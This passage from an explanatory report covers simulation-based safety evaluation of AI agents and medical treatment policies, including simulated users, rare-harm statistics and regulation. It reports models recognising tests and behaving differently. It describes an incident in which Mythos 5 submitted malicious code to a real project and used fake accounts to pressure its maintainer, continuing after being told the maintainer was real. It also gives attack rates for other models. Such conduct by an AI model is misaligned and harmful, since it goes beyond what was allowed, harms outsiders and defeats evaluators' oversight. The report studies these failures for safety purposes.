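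Simulated tools may also produce different errors from the real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. A simulator built only from the tools' documentation gave generic error messages instead of the server's own error codes. Using data on how the real tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real responses.

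*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a video-based simulator of robots running Google's Gemini Robotics policies. For the strongest policy, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.86 across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but the simulator underestimated how often the robot succeeded. Learned simulators therefore don't always overestimate success, so an evaluator can't correct their results just by subtracting a margin.

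A few real trials can correct such errors, as in *Sim2Val*, if simulated outcomes predict real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes SureSim, a similar method for robots. When the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was low, adding simulated runs did not make the estimate more precise than using the real trials alone.

### Customers who are too cooperative

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a customer played by a language model. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and compared the results with those from 31 simulated users, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2.

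The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models than with people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, while a person might begin by saying only that they need help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers were also less likely to blame the agent and more polite. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

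More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Four models trained to play users or sound human gave success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

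*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias varied with task difficulty. The researchers chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, based on five runs per task with a simulated customer. American participants then tried the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-4o. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

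Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably possible with simulated customers too. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the result for the 60% tasks. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so new runs with simulated customers would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it to 39%.

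The agent's success rate depended on both the simulator and the people used to test it. With the agent unchanged, its success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulated customers. With real participants on the 18 tasks, it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results predicted the second group's results less well, and testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal the difference between the groups.

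These studies measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they caused harm, and the participants were playing a role. Participants also often disagreed with the automatic score. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successes. Even so, the findings are a warning for safety tests, because if simulated customers rarely get angry or press for something against the rules, the agent has few chances to give in. The agent's score alone may not expose a bad simulator, since *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the most common way simulated users depart from their instructions hardly affects that score.

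Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### When the policy can recognise the test

A fixed dosing rule gives the same dose for the same recorded measurements, whether the patient is real or simulated. A language model also responds to signs that it is being tested, such as an unlikely story or a tool that behaves oddly. In the earlier formula for the probability of a course of treatment, the evaluator knew the policy $\pi$ and had to estimate the response $T$. With evaluation awareness, the model may follow one policy in the test and another in use, so even a simulator with a perfect $T$ can give the wrong answer.

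Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any reasoning about being overseen.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
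|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two other conventional tests had classification rates of 98.9% and 99.5%. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

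Replay removes most of these signs, which is unsurprising because real people wrote the messages. But similar rates in the first two rows don't prove that GPT-5.2 can't tell replayed conversations from real ones. The classifier judged each conversation on its own, without the paired comparison used in the test of the coding tools. The table also mainly covers chats, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls to simulated tools has many more chances to notice something wrong.

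Even a low level of awareness can undermine a strict safety claim. Suppose a model recognises 50 of 1,000 tests and misbehaves in two of the others. If its conduct in the recognised tests is no evidence of how it would have behaved had it not recognised them, its rate of misbehaviour across all 1,000 situations could be from 0.2% to 5.2%. This is Manski's worst-case calculation again, with the recognised tests in place of the patients who got a different treatment. It also assumes that the evaluator knows which tests the model recognised, but the model's output may not show this.

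There is some evidence that awareness changes behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' study, a remark about being tested or overseen was judged to have affected GPT-5.2's decision more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Experiments that alter awareness directly are more convincing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who changed a model's internal activations and found that it then behaved more as it does in ordinary use. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

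Awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and so expects no real consequences.

### Replaying the AISI incident

The second possibility became important after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment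 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated "personas". It may have attacked because it thought they weren't real. The log alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had known they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with altered information. In long tasks, an agent can't keep all its earlier work in view, so it continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, corrected its misleading wording about simulated people, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task, while a language model without internet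 access invented the tools' responses. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, running 25 continuations for each. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Because the researchers chose what to add, an unrecorded factor can't explain the change in answers. The clarifications changed the model's answers about the maintainer but not its actions, so a simple mistake about who was real can't fully explain the attacks.

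Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid arguments more often than the other models in the comparison, and all of its invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, so arguing that it was simulated was more likely to require bad arguments, which weakens this evidence of motivated reasoning. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence.

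Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since the gap was clear for only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The replay couldn't show why training had produced this behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues had too little information about the training to test their ideas about the cause. The replay also couldn't show how often a model would get into such a situation, because every run started just before the attack. The tools in the replay were simulated, and GPT-6 Astra suspected this so often that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

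### Newer models and the same doubt

To see whether the problem was wider, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The figure was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

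These rates depend heavily on the simulated environment. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped before attacking, they mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The language model playing the environment decided whether such steps succeeded. GPT-5.5's rate of zero therefore doesn't show that it would refrain if attacking were easier.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models did so in less than 10%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. It may have done so partly because it thought nothing was real, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

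The low rates for newer Claude models may mean that these models are better behaved, or just better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

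Evaluators should be slower to dismiss bad results just because a model said it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 said this while dealing with real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that such awareness appears in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even when the model identifies the test as a simulation in its reasoning.

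## How much can a simulator say about rare harm, and what other evidence is needed?

One attack in a simulated test can reveal a problem, but a long series of runs without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because its strength depends on how closely the simulator matches reality as well as on the number of runs. More computing power allows almost unlimited runs but doesn't make the simulator more realistic. Claims about rare harm therefore also need evidence from real use, which developers usually gather in stages.

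### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*, and it works well for more than about 30 runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) describes its use in drug regulation, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

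If OpenAI replayed one million conversations and found no failures of a given kind, the rule would give an upper limit of 3 in a million for the failure rate. If the true rate were one in ten million, the replay would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the upper limit would then be 30 times the true rate. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million conversations with no such failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure this rare.

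Such failures matter because language models are used so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure in one reply in ten million would happen about 250 times a day, and a failure in three replies in a million about 7,500 times.

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grader misses half of them, the upper limit doubles. The limit also rises when evaluators look for unknown kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues set a limit of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, allowing for up to ten such kinds, each of which might go unnoticed if it appeared fewer than ten times. Evaluators can therefore rule out a behaviour only if it would produce about 20 expected cases, instead of three,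 which makes the limit nearly seven times what the rule of three would give.

Runs can also fail to be independent. If a million conversations come from 100,000 people, and failures depend mostly on who is talking to the model, the sample may provide little more information than 100,000 independent runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Length matters in simulations too, because a simulation that ends after ten steps gives no information about harm that appears at step 50.

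### The simulator's error sets a floor

The rule of three limits the failure rate in the simulator. To say anything about the real rate, the evaluator must add the simulator's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between whole simulated and real trajectories, so that the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean runs,

$$p_{\text{real}}\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}+\varepsilon$$

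If a policy completes ten million simulated runs without a failure, we can bound its simulated failure rate at 3 in ten million. But if the real rate can exceed the simulated rate by as much as $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the bound on the real rate is 1.00003%. Another billion runs without a failure would lower that bound by less than 0.00003 percentage points, because more runs don't reduce $\varepsilon$.

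This limit matters in practice. Suppose a simulator of insulin pumps is perfect except that its pumps never block, while real pumps block in 1% of treatments. The distance is then 1%. If every blockage causes serious harm, the real rate of harm is 1%, and no number of simulated treatments will reveal it.

Errors accumulate at each step, so an error of 1% over a whole treatment would be excellent for a simulator fitted to hospital records. To support a claim that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, that error would have to be below one in a million. Checking this directly for a harmful event would take about three million real treatments under the new policy, which would make the simulator unnecessary.

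The limit can be much lower if the evaluator knows more about the error. If no harmful course of events is more than $k$ times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real failure rate is at most $k$ times the simulated one. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. If that were the largest possible error, ten million simulated runs without a failure would put the real rate below about 6 in a million. But OpenAI measured these errors for behaviours that occurred at least twice in 100,000 replies, and the errors for rarer behaviours could be larger. If the simulator leaves out the cause of a failure, as with the blocked pump, no value of $k$ is large enough.

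### Sampling more of the risky cases

When failures are concentrated in a recognisable group of cases, an evaluator can test more of those cases and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about violence, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of these, or one in ten million conversations overall. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 1,000 on violence and probably no failures.

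Suppose the evaluator instead picks 500,000 conversations about violence and 500,000 others. About 50 of the first group will fail. Conversations about violence make up a thousandth of normal use, so the estimated overall rate is $0.001\times 50/500{,}000$, or one in ten million, which is correct.

However, the upper limit is now higher. The evaluator has tested only 500,000 ordinary conversations, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 in a million on their failure rate, which is 60 times the estimated rate. Oversampling gives a precise estimate of failures in the cases the evaluator thought were risky, but the evaluator has to assume that failures elsewhere are rare.

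Williams and colleagues suggest extending OpenAI's method with this kind of sampling, but the extended method would still miss dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

### Making a model fail more often

A model's harmful answers to a particular prompt can also be very rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

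To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues created an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activations as it wrote. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and used importance weights to estimate the original's rate of harmful answers. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. By comparison, 500 answers from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

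Conditions for importance sampling are much better here than in a hospital. The evaluator can calculate both models' probabilities exactly, so there is no hidden confounding. The evaluator can also choose the unsafe model to improve coverage. The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But direct sampling used 10,000 answers per request, so it could not verify estimates much below one in 10,000.

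A small change in the prompt can also change the estimated risk more than any sampling error. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model reworded the request. An estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to people who ask the same thing in other words.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on events as rare as one in a billion. The researchers changed a language model's weights step by step to make an event more likely, while a penalty kept the altered model close to the original. In most tests, the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing in a short text. These events are harmless, but the researchers could calculate their true probabilities from the model's next-word predictions.

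For such events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the smaller of two models, 95% of estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for events so rare, but a developer would need to allow for this error in a safety claim. The method has also not yet been shown to work as well for complex failures, such as an agent deleting a database, where it is harder to tell whether the model is getting closer to the event.

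Both methods can miss a type of failure. Suppose a model reveals dangerous information through direct instructions in 10% of its failures and within a story in the other 90%. If the altered model gives only direct instructions, nearly every estimate will be ten times too low. The weights may still look stable, and Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high, as it did in the earlier never-treat example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can waste auditing effort, and proposes a way to score estimates that accounts for both problems.

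### Following up promising partial answers

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They start many answers, pause them at intervals, and make extra copies of those that seem likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten seem likely to fail. The evaluator replaces those ten with 500 copies and keeps 500 of the other 990. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each copy gets a weight of 0.01/500, or 1/50,000. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000.

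Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever signal the evaluator uses to choose the promising answers. A good signal makes the method more efficient, and they take theirs from the model's internal activations. They report that it improved estimates on several safety-related tasks for both small and large models. But a single run can still be unreliable. If a failure usually begins with an answer that looks harmless, most runs will miss it, and a few will give estimates that are far too high.

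These methods reduce the number of runs needed, but they can't reduce $\varepsilon$. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations with a simulated user. If that user is more polite than real users, the method will give a precise estimate of the model's failure rate with polite users, which may differ from its failure rate with real ones.

### Forecasting from a smaller set of prompts

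Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous prompt that a model would meet in a large deployment. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt in a small set, and found that the highest probabilities grew in a regular way as the set got larger. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

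$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\;\approx\;\alpha+\beta\ln n$$

They fitted this line to the ten most dangerous prompts and extended it. Suppose the fitted probability is one in a million ($10^{-6}$) for $n=100$ and one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) for $n=1{,}000$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is therefore about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for 100,000. A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 prompts could still receive a prompt in real use that regularly makes it fail.

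When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all test set-ups, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of that answer.

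The forecasts rest on the assumptions that the line continues beyond the data and that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues checked the first for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. The second may be roughly true of ordinary users from one month to the next, but they note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

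### Testing for hazards defined in advance

Another way to study rare harm is to look for the dangerous decision instead of its outcome. Festor and colleagues based the four hazardous decisions in their replay of the AI Clinician on expert opinion and earlier research. They counted how often each occurred among the recorded situations where it was possible:

| Hazardous decision | Recorded situations | Clinicians' rate |
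|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous recommendations than the clinicians in every category except the third, where the difference could have been due to chance. The significance test treated every data point as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the published *p*-values suggest.

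Festor and colleagues retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records, which they had found by trial and error was enough to change its behaviour. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps for low blood pressure that the old policy had left untreated. It made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, while the old policy made 7% fewer. They counted these decisions in the same records they had used for training, so the improvement might be smaller for new patients.

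A reduction of 12% is also modest for decisions that the researchers describe as "obviously" dangerous. The definitions use only recorded measurements and doses, so developers could block recommendations that meet them. But some of these recommendations may have been right. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have done so deliberately. They may also deliberately raise blood pressure after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. The records probably still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure clinicians had decided not to treat.

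Like other kinds of replay, this approach avoids the simulator's error, but it covers only hazards that somebody thought of, and it is still limited by how few rare situations the data contain. Even if the policy had made no hazardous recommendations in the 661 situations in the third category, its true rate there could have been as high as about 0.5%. Such situations made up 0.07% of the data, so lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would require about 4.5 million data points.

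### How regulators judge simulations

Regulators of medical devices judge a simulation by its intended use. Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, developers first state the question and the model's *context of use*, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then assess how much the decision depends on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence they need, though the standard sets no single pass mark. They must check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its outputs with real measurements, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

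The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this framework as the basis for its 2023 guidance on simulations in medical device applications. The guidance distinguishes calibration, which is agreement with the data used to fit the model, from validation against independent data. It also recommends assessing how relevant the validation is to the context of use. A sepsis simulator that accurately predicts the results of doctors' usual doses could fail this assessment if the new policy chose different doses. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so most simulators fitted to hospital records would fall outside it. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar risk-based procedure for AI models used to support decisions about drugs.

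The best-known medical example is a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it in place of animal tests for algorithms that control insulin pumps. Its equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body, and its developers based the model of meals on tracer experiments with 204 people who did not have diabetes. It has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

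The simulator was used only to help decide whether an algorithm was ready for small, closely supervised studies in people, and trials still followed. One of the resulting systems, Control-IQ, went through a six-month randomised trial with 168 participants. Those using it spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% in the control group. None of the 112 people using the system had severe hypoglycemia, but by the rule of three, that is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.7% over six months. The developers also had to revise the simulator. The 2013 version, for instance, better described what happens when glucose gets too low, which is the most important harm for an insulin pump.

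United Nations rules for automated driving also limit what simulation can replace. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation for situations that are difficult to create on a track or a public road. Manufacturers must show that the tool is valid for those situations and that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the regulation's own track tests. The UN's wider guidelines for automated driving combine simulation with an audit of the manufacturer, track tests, tests on public roads, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. They also call for assessing the whole set of simulation tools, including its data, its software and the people who run it.

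### Running silently beside people

After a policy has done well in simulation and replay, the usual next step is "shadow mode", which Imperial planned for the AI Clinician. Shadow mode can show how often the policy would make a hazardous decision for current patients.

Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, tried a preliminary version with recorded patients. Three intensive care consultants saw the histories of ten patients, chose doses, and stated how uncertain they were. The researchers then checked how often the recorded doses, and those chosen by the AI Clinician and a newer policy, fell outside the range that any of the three would accept. For vasopressors, 23% of the AI Clinician's doses did, compared with 3% of the recorded doses and 3% of the newer policy's. For fluids, the AI Clinician did slightly better than the recorded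 doctors, at 10% compared with 13%.

Ten patients are too few for a firm conclusion, and a dose that three consultants reject is not necessarily harmful. The researchers say a useful policy must be similar enough to doctors' decisions to be safe but different enough to improve care. A check like this is most useful for finding decisions to examine before a trial.

### Limited trials

In a first trial, doctors usually see the policy's advice and can reject it. This protects patients, but the results apply to the policy and the doctors together. If doctors reject one recommendation in ten, and those are the dangerous ones, the trial provides no evidence that the policy would be safe without doctors checking its advice.

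Ruling out rare harm also requires large trials. To show that a serious event affects fewer than one in 1,000 patients, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a single case, and this works only if the event is very rare without the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in a planned 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a larger one from another period.

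Deaths from sepsis are far more common, which makes extra deaths hard to notice. If a policy raised mortality from 20% to 21%, a randomised trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The trial of early vasopressors by Peake and colleagues had 1,000 patients in total. Even a trial that most hospitals would consider large could therefore miss one extra death per 100 patients.

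### Monitoring after release

Even a large trial tests a policy only in particular places and over a particular period. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a learned policy may work badly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. Monitoring therefore has to continue for as long as the policy is in use.

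Estimating how often a rare harm occurs also requires a reliable count of both failures and uses. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. Many people never report a problem, and nobody knows exactly how many took the drug. An AI developer can often do better by checking a random sample of all conversations, as OpenAI does when it compares its forecasts with real rates. But the sample has to be large, and a grader must be able to recognise the harm from the conversation alone.

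Releasing a model gradually limits the damage while this evidence accumulates. Suppose a developer with 2.5 billion messages a day sends 0.1% of them to a new model and can detect every failure. After 12 days, the new model has answered 30 million messages. If it hasn't failed, its failure rate for that kind of traffic is probably below one in ten million. If the true rate is one in a million, the developer should expect about 30 failures in those 12 days, compared with 30,000 under a full release. The developer can count these failures only after they have affected people, so gradual release is suitable only for harms that are tolerable in small numbers.
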